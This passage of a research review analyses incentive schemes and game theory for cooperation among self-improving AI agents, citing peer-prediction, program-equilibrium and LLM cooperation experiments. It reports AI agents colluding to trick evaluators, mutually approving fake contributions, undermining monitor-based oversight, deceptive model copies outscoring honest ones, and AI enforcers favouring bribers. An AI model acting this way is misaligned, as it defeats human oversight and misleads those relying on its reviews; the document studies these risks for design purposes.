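Peer prediction avoids this outcome if the operator knows the three probabilities. An approval from A then implies that B will certainly approve. If A approved a flawed contribution and B reported the flaw, A's payment would be the logarithm of zero, an unlimited loss. Neither agent therefore gains by lying when the other is truthful.

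Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme without verification can guarantee to elicit more than the agents' common knowledge unless it assumes something about what they know. Peer prediction relies on such an assumption, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the operator's or the predictor's probabilities are.

The criticism applies more directly to discoveries. In slides on their method, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no incentive to report information that has no bearing on anyone else's answer. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no agent can be sure it is the only one that knows, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. An operator could instead have several agents review each discovery, and then use peer prediction to score the reviews. The reviews would be related because they all depend on the quality of the work,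 even if only one agent could have produced that work.

### Whether agents settle on honesty

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 people recruited online. In each round, every player privately received one of two kinds of candy, then claimed to have one kind or the other. Each player's payment depended on their own claim and those of others in the group. Players saw a summary of past claims but couldn't talk to one another.

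In the first version, each player got $1.50 if everyone claimed one particular candy, while honesty paid $0.91 on average. Players received their average over all 20 rounds. By the last round, about 46% of groups had settled on always claiming that candy, and only about 5% on telling the truth. When both candies paid equally well, 36% of groups settled on claiming the one that players were slightly more likely to receive.

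Gao and colleagues then changed the payments so that identical claims paid $0.15 each and honesty paid $0.50. Groups almost never settled on identical claims any more, but none settled on honesty. When players instead got a flat $0.90 a round whatever they claimed, two thirds were truthful throughout. Telling the truth took no effort in this game, so payments that depended on claims could only give players a reason to look for a strategy that paid more than honesty. The results may not carry over to reviews that take work, where flat pay would reward reviewers that skip the work.

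Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, observe that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest payoff under peer prediction, and look for ways to make it the one agents would naturally choose. Rewarding improvement, with a predictor that learns, has the same aim. The candy experiment suggests that making empty agreement unattractive may not be enough. But in a survey cited by Gao and colleagues, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related scoring method rewarded honesty.

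Amii, a Canadian AI institute, summarises research showing that equilibria in which nobody evaluates carefully are unavoidable if agents can coordinate. An operator could try to break these equilibria by sometimes comparing a report with that of a trusted reviewer. In the instruction-file example, if everyone else always reports success, a reviewer whose trial failed loses 0.28 by reporting the failure when the operator compares its report with one of theirs, and gains only 0.07 when the comparison is with a trusted reviewer's. The operator would therefore need to use the trusted reviewer in at least 80% of comparisons.

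If the operator can sometimes see the result of the reviewer's own trial, an ordinary fine works with far fewer checks. At a 5% chance of detection, a fine of 6 is enough.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even if all agents are honest, peer prediction can reward the wrong ones. As an illustration that does not come from any of these papers, suppose a question has two equally likely answers. Two copies of one model always agree with each other and are right 70% of the time. A third, unrelated model is right 90% of the time.

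If the predictor accounts for these patterns, it can infer one copy's answer from the other's with certainty, so each copy scores ln 2, or 0.69, for predicting the other. The third model, which is the most accurate, agrees with a copy only 66% of the time, so each scores 0.05 for predicting the other. In total, each copy gets 0.75 and the third model gets 0.10, and none of the three could score higher by lying.

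An owner that can register many agents could therefore earn more by entering copies. The operator could refuse to score copies against one another, but only if it knew which agents were copies. The general remedy is again to make the group diverse, but in an open network the operator does not choose who joins.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in which one, two or three were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest copies still scored better when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a copy that alone switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score.

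They also ran the method on models from three different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and found the same advantage for weak predictors, so the scores do more than measure resemblance to the majority. But each deceptive model made up its own false answers. Models that agreed on a single false answer could predict one another much better, and agreeing may be easier for agents that know one another's code.

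*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar score within a group of models that train themselves. The models answer in turn, and the last one sees all the earlier answers before giving the group's final answer. Each earlier answer gets a score for how much it helps predict the final one, and that score determines its weight in training. The method depends on the models being different enough for the final answer to be usually better than any single model's. If they share a misconception, the final answer will probably contain it too, and training will reinforce it.

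## Repeated play, conditional commitments and agents that change themselves

All the remedies so far rely on an operator that pays, fines or scores the agents. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can instead refuse to cooperate with any agent that has cheated. Agents that can read one another's code can make their cooperation conditional on that code before they first meet. But both methods work only if agents keep behaving as they promised, and a self-improvement network is meant to change its agents.

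### Repetition in place of payments

In the ten-agent network without rewards, an agent's payoff was 3 higher if it held back than if it contributed, whatever the others did. That calculation assumed that agents choose only once. If they choose in every round, with no fixed end, what they do now can affect how the others treat them later. An agent's *discount factor*, δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. δ is low if the agent is impatient or expects its owner to shut it down soon.

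Under a strategy called *grim trigger*, an agent contributes until somebody defects and then never contributes again. The following calculation applies this strategy to the ten-agent network and does not come from any of the papers named here. Suppose *h* of the ten agents are not saboteurs. They know who the saboteurs are and expect no contributions from them, so all *h* stop contributing for good only if one of the *h* defects.

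Leaving aside the damage done by saboteurs, each of the *h* agents gets *h* − 4 per round while cooperation lasts. A defector gets *h* − 1 in one round and 0 in all later rounds. Contributing is therefore at least as good as defecting if

(*h* − 4)/(1 − δ) ≥ *h* − 1, or δ ≥ 3/(*h* − 1)

If all ten agents cooperate, each has to value the next round at least a third as much as the present one for cooperation to last. If only five cooperate, each has to value it at least three-quarters as much. If only four cooperate, each gives up 4 to contribute and gets 4 back from the group, so it loses nothing if cooperation ends, and cooperation can't be sustained however patient the agents are.

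The damage from saboteurs cancels out if agents have to stay in the network, because contributors and defectors suffer it equally. If agents can leave and get 0, they escape the damage once cooperation ends. This makes the end of cooperation a milder punishment, so agents need to be more patient:

| Agents that are not saboteurs | Lowest δ if agents can't leave | Lowest δ if agents can leave |
|---|---|---|
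| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3/7 | None is enough |
| 5 | 3/4 | None is enough |
| 4 | None is enough | None is enough |

Cooperation can thus disappear abruptly as conditions get slightly worse. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a similar effect in a model where news of a defection spreads through a social network. The largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everybody to nobody as conditions gradually change. They also point out that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria. In the ten-agent network, never contributing is still one of them.

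### Defectors that pass for saboteurs

Grim trigger also depends on agents knowing who the saboteurs are. Suppose they see only the total number of contributions and tolerate one missing, in case there is a saboteur. If there is none, any one agent can stop contributing and get 9 per round instead of 6 without the others reacting. If the agents tolerate no missing contributions, a single saboteur ends cooperation in the first round.

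Sugaya and Wolitzky's *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020) proves that this problem can destroy cooperation in large groups. Some players in its model are "bad apples" that always defect. When a rational player imitates them, the others see exactly what they would have seen with one more bad apple. In a large group, nobody can predict the number of bad apples precisely, so one more is hardly surprising. With 1,000 agents that each have an independent 10% chance of being a bad apple, imitating one changes the probability of any given reaction by at most about four percentage points. Rational players therefore almost always defect, however patient they are.

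Even a few defectors make it hard to detect another agent imitating them. In a large group with an average of ten defectors, the limit on detection is about 13 percentage points. If everybody knew the exact number of defectors, as the grim trigger calculation assumes, one more would stand out.

The theorem holds even if all players see everything the others do. They can then identify a defector, but in the games the theorem covers, they cannot punish it without punishing everyone else too. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, show that cooperation in large groups depends on being able to push a defector's payoff below the group's average. Voluntary rewards are not enough, because players who send money to contributors lose at least as much as the recipients gain. A player that neither contributes nor sends money therefore still does better than average.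 Fines that defectors cannot refuse can solve the problem. Dealing in pairs with partners whose identity is known can also solve it, because the others can refuse to deal with the defector and keep cooperating among themselves.

Agents that share improvements only with partners with a good record may therefore be able to cooperate without an operator, if a cheat can't return under a new name. Open networks such as EinsteinArena can't select partners this way.

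The 2020 theorem applies only if the amount an agent saves by defecting does not become negligible compared with the largest payoffs at stake as the group grows. If each contribution were worth 1 to every one of a million agents, even a tiny chance of ending cooperation might deter an agent from defecting to save 3.

### Programs that read one another

Agents that meet only once cannot retaliate later, but their owners can let them read each other's code first. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

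Suppose two agents can each make a contribution that lowers the contributor's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Tennenholtz's program contributes if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise holds back, so two copies cooperate. A player that submits any other program against it gets at most 0, because Tennenholtz's program then holds back.

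Tennenholtz proves that the same idea works for any number of players and any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while all the others were punishing it. In the ten-agent network, however, a single saboteur with a different program would make the other nine withhold their contributions. If the programs tolerated one different program, a rational owner could submit one that never contributes and get 9 instead of 6. As in repeated play, the agents can't tell whether an owner is malicious or just free riding, even though they can read the code and see what its program will do.

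Checking for copies is also fragile, because a single extra space would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both programs cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects would get 3 in only 1% of cases, or 0.03 on average, instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

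*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the simulation method to many more outcomes, but proves that the method cannot achieve all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

### Why two proof-seeking programs cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. Its program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It can therefore cooperate with programs quite different from itself. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

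When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, which seems circular. Critch, Dennis and Russell put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

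1. Suppose P has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the first program cooperates, and another that the second one does.
2. Each program will find the proof about the other and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The first two steps rely only on how the programs work. The system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

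Critch and colleagues explain the fourth step, which can look like a trick, with a sentence about itself: "If this sentence is verified, the programs will cooperate." If the programs verify this sentence, they can also verify that they will cooperate, and that second verification makes them cooperate. This is what the sentence states, so it is true. The reasoning also serves as a verification of the sentence, so the programs do cooperate.

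The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. This happens because the same argument now makes defection self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a rule like FairBot's.

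A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch and colleagues show that two programs still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, but programs that try a known proof first could finish almost at once.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their other program, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot would therefore exploit an obedient agent that contributes to everyone, so conditional cooperation among rational agents does not necessarily protect obedient ones.

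### When agents know only part of the code

Few AI agents can read one another completely. An agent may know only which company made another agent, or how that agent answered some test questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases.

They first formalised the existing theory in Lean, a proof-checking language. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and Lean checked every theorem. This work corrected one of the examples given by Critch and colleagues. It also settled what happens when a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. The first program never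 cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it exploits the second, which cooperates.

In Duclaux and colleagues' model of *partial transparency*, a program receives a probability for each program it might be facing, instead of seeing the other program's code. It cooperates if there is a high enough probability that the other program is one it would cooperate with. They call this required probability the program's caution.

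They prove that partial information is useless if players can change how their programs act without changing what the other side observes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium in which players do not choose at random. Test results are one example of such information. If an agent can tell a test from a real exchange, it can cooperate in every test and defect afterwards, so the results give the other side no reason to cooperate.

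Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight simple programs, using the payoffs from the two-agent example above. Programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

They then varied transparency from 0 to 1, measured as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removed. In one set of simulations, which used information about how programs behaved, every equilibrium at a caution of 0.8 was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, and it was 1 for programs that required certainty.

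These thresholds depend on an assumption that Duclaux and colleagues had to make about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but there was no single threshold. The eight programs, each a few lines long, are also very different from language models. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among advanced models too, but they did not test this.

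### Cooperation that an operator does not want

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. Some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another. In debate, for example, two models argue against each other so that a judge can see the flaws in both cases. In oversight, one model monitors another and reports misbehaviour.

Suppose two agents have both broken the rules and each could report the other. If each would gain by reporting but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Information that helps agents sustain honest sharing can therefore also help them collude. Duclaux and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents worked together to trick their evaluator, even when doing so seemed to leave them worse off.

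For example, Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms should normally compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing programs harms customers. In a sharing network, the danger is greatest when agents review one another's contributions. Two agents that can read each other's code could each approve the other's fake contributions on condition that the other does the same. An operator might therefore let contributors inspect one another but hide reviewers' identities and code. This would be difficult if the same agents both contributed and reviewed, or if reviewers could recognise a contributor by its work.

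### Promises that must bind the next version

Reading an agent's code is useful only if the agent keeps running that code. If the agent can install an update without the others noticing, it can change its behaviour without changing what they observe. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues then implies that what the other agents saw earlier gives them no reason to cooperate.

Agents may also break promises by accident. Suppose ten agents follow grim trigger, so a single defection ends cooperation for good, and each agent has a 1% chance per round of an update that makes it stop contributing. The chance that all ten are still cooperating after ten rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 50 rounds, it is below 1%. Under a more forgiving rule, cooperation would survive some of these accidents, but agents would also have more room to defect deliberately.

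A binding promise therefore has to cover the agent's future versions and any versions they create. Researchers have studied this as the problem of how an agent can trust its *successor*. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the same problem as trusting another agent, because in both cases an agent's results depend on the choices of another agent that may be too complex for it to predict fully. If the argument is right, a good theory of cooperation would also explain how an agent can safely change itself, and neither problem can be much easier than the other.

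Löb's theorem makes it difficult for an agent to trust a successor if it accepts only successors whose reasoning it can prove reliable. A system that could prove "everything this system proves is true" could prove any statement, including false ones. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and each generation has to rely on weaker reasoning than the last. The Alignment Forum's entry on *tiling agents* calls this inability to establish trust the *Löbian obstacle*.

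A companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, compares ways of choosing a successor with strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its toy model, a program has to say "yes" when offered chocolate, which can stand for keeping a promise. It must also decide whether to accept another program as its successor. It wins if it keeps the promise and so does every later program in the line. These are the main rules that the post considers:

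- *Accept no successor.* This is safe but rules out all change, and corresponds to always defecting.
- *Accept only exact copies.* This corresponds to Tennenholtz's program and is just as fragile.
- *Accept a successor only with a proof that it is a winner.* Because of the Löbian obstacle, a program with this rule would reject even its own copy.
- *Accept a successor only with a proof that if the present program is a winner, the successor is too.* This looks like FairBot's rule, but it accepts every successor, including those that break the promise.

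The last rule fails because accepting a bad successor makes the present program a loser. The statement "if the present program is a winner, the successor is too" is then true, because it applies only when the present program is a winner. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

The post repairs the rule by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it breaks the promise itself, in two if it accepts a successor that does, and so on. Under the repaired rule, a program accepts a successor only with a proof that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the present program. The present program keeps its promise, so it can't lose in one step. Neither can any successor it accepts, so the present program can't lose in two steps either. The same argument extends to any number of steps. A program with this rule can accept a copy of itself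 and some modified versions.

The comparison between successors and strangers has limits. Commenters on the 2017 post note that an agent can build its successor in a closed test environment and inspect the actual code, whereas a stranger might supply fake code. One training run described earlier guarded against fake code by checking each machine's software before admitting it, but agents that keep changing would need a new check after every update. Retaliation also differs, because an agent can stop cooperating with a stranger that cheats but may no longer be running when its successor breaks a promise.

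The toy models also provide little insight into improvement. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* considers a line of agents that each answer a difficult mathematical question and then design a successor. Its solution has every agent hand its work to the same fixed program, so the line continues but never gets better. A closing comment says that the next version of the problem should involve real self-improvement and not just self-reproduction, but explicitly leaves open how to formalise that.

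### Known payoffs, fixed players and fixed abilities

Most of the proofs so far assume that payoffs are known, at least within certain limits. Small mistakes about payoffs can reverse a prediction. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus any bonus. The agent that chooses the lower number gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they choose the same number.

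If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that switches to 6 gets 10, and the other then does best by choosing 5. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. Without the bonus, both choosing 7 would be an equilibrium, and the best one for everybody. An operator that did not know about the bonus might therefore expect the best possible service and get the worst. With more quality levels, this can happen even if the bonus is tiny compared with what is at stake.

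The models also fix who is playing and what they can do. Grim trigger requires a known number of honest agents, and the simulated populations could not create programs beyond the eight they were given. Program equilibrium treats the people who submit the programs as the players. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this leaves open how an agent could work out or learn a cooperative strategy for itself. Experiments with language models can test whether repetition and binding agreements have the predicted effects, but a model that cooperates may stop doing so after an update.

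The assumption that abilities stay fixed is the hardest to accept in a theory of self-improvement. In another example, which does not come from these papers, all ten agents follow grim trigger but one has improved much faster than the rest. It still gives up 4 to contribute, but each contribution is now worth only *b* to it instead of 1. It will keep contributing only if its discount factor is at least (4 − *b*)/(9*b*). When *b* is 1, this threshold is 1/3, as before. When *b* is 0.5, it rises to 7/9, and once *b* falls to 0.4, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The most capable agent could therefore be the first to stop sharing, even though its contributions may be the most useful to the others.

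## Experiments with rules meant to sustain cooperation

Several research groups have tested whether language models cooperate under the rules that theory recommends. In these experiments, models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for points. Their abilities stay the same throughout, whatever they give one another. The results therefore show how models respond to rules, but not whether a network of agents that improve one another would be stable. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied agents that update themselves while exchanging rewards with their neighbours, but those agents only learn how to act in a given game.

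### The same games under different rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games against one another in every combination. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Two of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game with three players. In the third, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the fourth, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.

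The researchers then added one of these rules at a time:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: players get new partners every round and see each partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also shows what that partner's former partners had done, and so on.
- *Mediation*: a player can let a mediator act for it. The mediator's choice depends on who else has delegated.
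- *Contracts*: players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which to use. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does. A mediator can cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting.

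Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can support full cooperation in equilibrium, as long as the fuller version of reputation is used and future rounds are likely enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Rule | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
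| None | 0.072 ± 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 ± 0.097 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 ± 0.138 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 ± 0.141 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 ± 0.082 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 ± 0.037 | 0.999 |

The margins of error of neighbouring rules overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but every rule did clearly better than having no rule. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more than average became more common. With no rule, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it removed the models that played badly, and the remaining models cooperated almost all the time. This is encouraging for networks whose owners copy whatever earns most, although the simulation included only six existing models and could not produce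 a new one that exploited the rules.

Contracts also moved points between models. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. The benefits can therefore be divided unevenly even when the average score is high.

### Why reputation did worse than repetition

Under repetition, an agent that cooperates can expect its partner to reciprocate, whereas under reputation it relies on a stranger to read its record and reward it. The models mostly failed to reward good records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

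Many agents had bad records from the start, since all models except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods and pricing games. A defection is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have been punishing a cheat. The fuller version of reputation includes the history needed to tell punishment from cheating, but models did slightly worse with it. Models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their decisions under reputation, far more often than under the other rules.

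Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra history became clutter, and that the models had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. He cautions that a different design might do better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was *less* likely. This does not fit the theory, because future rounds are what give a good record its value.

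The agents in *CoopEval* also had to play whichever partner they were given. In RepuNet, the system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents form opinions from their own encounters and from gossip, and can change whom they deal with. Cooperative agents formed clusters and exploitative ones became isolated. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports that RepuNet raised cooperation in public goods games from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut ties to defectors. This agrees with the theory that cooperation in large groups can survive if agents can refuse to deal with a cheat. But according to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a study of gossip among self-interested agents, Ren and colleagues included altruistic agents from the start, so the result may not carry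 over to a population without any.

### A market under attack

Ng and Shen built a simulated market to compare eight sets of rules. Each of 18 agents, all run by the model DeepSeek-V3, can make one of three goods and benefits only from consuming the other two. Agents barter with their neighbours, and an agent can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Four programs that always cheat joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, by which time they made up 47% of the market. The table gives the average total gain of an honest agent over 200 rounds:

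| Rule | How it works | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties | Agents see reputation scores and choose their neighbours | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program fines and suspends agents that often cheat | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a contract pays its victim 6 | 1,130 |
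| Reputation | Agents see reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims pay 1 to file a complaint | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 |

Reputation scores alone did not help, but agents gained 22% more when they could also use the scores to choose their neighbours. Court and private sanctions did worst because agents had to give up some of their own payoff to punish a cheat, so each had a reason to leave the punishing to others.

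The poor result for contracts contradicts *CoopEval*, probably because agents made the contracts differently. In *CoopEval*, players voted once on a contract for the whole game. In the market, two agents had to negotiate and sign a new contract for each deal. Many refused or never replied, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without rules. An operator that requires a separate agreement for every contribution might discourage sharing in the same way.

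Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models and rewrote their instructions six times to find the most damaging attack on mediation. In the strongest version, attackers privately told honest agents about a real trade, then added an accusation nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent attractive offers they never intended to honour. Honest agents gained 13.3% less than they had with the simple cheats, but the market did not collapse.

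The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little. Their first attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%, a bigger change than the loss from the strongest attack. They attribute this to the extra trading the attackers brought, but it could also be chance. The drop in trade is better evidence that the strongest attack did real damage, since honest agents traded with one another 28.5% less in the 50 rounds after it began.

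Mediation was also easier here than it would be in a network that shares improvements, because the mediator only had to exchange countable goods. The operator of such a network could likewise hold two agents' contributions until both had arrived, which would stop either agent from taking without giving. It would still need a verifier to check whether the contributions were any good.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

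*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents simple games as 1,535 stories about AI risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each of 15 models played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all cases. In Prisoner's Dilemmas they did so in 47%, with results ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

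The researchers then added one of five rules to the story: an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, payments between the players, or a mediator that privately recommends an action to each player. They wrote each rule in four styles, from conversational to heavily moral, and tried all 20 versions on six models. Without a rule, the models reached the best outcome 62% of the time. Contracts raised this by 3 percentage points and the mediator by 31. Averaged over the rules, the gains ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2, with Qwen3 30B gaining 26.

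These gains are weaker evidence about incentives than the *CoopEval* scores, because the rules were only extra sentences in a prompt. A model that follows a mediator's recommendation may be following the prompt rather than responding to incentives.

The wording of the prompts affected models' choices even without a rule. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the best joint outcome 10.6 points less common in Prisoner's Dilemmas and games of Chicken, averaged over 14 models. When the prompts contained only the payoffs and no story, models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. This may partly explain why models almost never cooperated in *CoopEval* without a rule, since its prompts gave the payoffs and told each model to pursue its own.

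Some rules backfired in Chicken, where each player can swerve or go straight and the worst outcome is a crash, which happens when both go straight. Contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models often went straight after learning that the other player would swerve. Agents that review contributions could face a similar problem if one careful reviewer is enough, because a promise by one to do the work would give the other a reason to skip it.

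### Enforcers that take payments

Operators may also use AI agents to enforce their rules. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested this in 4,320 five-player public goods games. One player in each game was a leader that could fine the others. In some games, players could also offer the leader private payments, which it could accept without promising anything in return.

Leaders run by GPT-5.6 Luna were much more lenient towards players that offered to pay. Leaders instructed only to maximise their own payoff fined free riders that offered nothing an average of 7.7 points, and those that made an offer 1.8 points. Leaders instructed to put the group's earnings first showed the same bias, with average fines of 2.3 points without an offer and 0.7 with one. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions.

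Groups run by Claude Haiku 5.5 failed differently. Players rarely offered payments, and leaders did not favour the players that did. But leaders with purely selfish instructions imposed larger fines when payments were possible, even on players that had offered nothing, and the group's earnings fell by 11.5%.

Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines did not reliably help. When Baltaji and Varshney added a free rider that offered the leader one point every round, earnings in the GPT-5.6 Luna groups fell by 15% to 19% without disclosure and by 20% to 26% with it. The missing contribution could not explain most of the loss under disclosure. This may be because disclosure lets players see when paying the leader works. Under selfish leaders, players whose offers had protected them from a fine kept paying and free riding in 94% of cases with disclosure, compared with 75% without it.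 Under leaders that put the group first, however, disclosure made this less common.

### Better rules or better aims?

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that even well-enforced rules have a limit. A contract is *incomplete* if it cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions. It must then apply the same terms to all of them, even if the agents know which situation they are in.

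Let W\* be the highest total payoff possible in a given situation, and W̄ the highest total in any equilibrium between self-interested agents under the contract. The *cooperation gap* is the average of W\* − W̄ over all situations. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap is above zero for every mechanism, assuming that, whatever the mechanism, there is some chance of a situation in which no best joint outcome is an equilibrium.

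The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the main question is when the assumption is true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything that matters, which they consider unrealistic, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

As an illustration with numbers not from the paper, suppose a careful contribution in the ten-agent network costs its maker 4 and gives all ten agents 1 each, as before, while a careless one costs 1 and gives them 0.2 each. If the verifier cannot tell them apart, both earn the same reward, so the maker gains 2.2 by being careless, although the group's total payoff falls by 5. Huang and colleagues' solution relies on *prosocial* agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times the group's total, where λ is above zero. In this example, an agent would choose careful work if λ were at least 2.2/5,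 or 0.44.

They tested the idea on five models in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a hidden choice between high and low effort, which contracts could not mention. These are the average scores for reaching the best joint outcome, out of 100:

| Instruction to the models | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| No instruction about aims | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
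| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The first row supports the claim that contracts leave a gap when effort is hidden. When no effort was hidden, the gap under enforced contracts was only 16 points, which could have been due to chance. The middle row is the most surprising, because models given no instruction about aims did about as well under a contract that nobody enforced as under one that a program enforced. The last row is less informative, because models were instructed to pursue exactly what the researchers measured.

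In a fishing game, enforced contracts performed poorly even though a good one was possible. The models set catch limits far too low and renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds when their contract was inefficient.

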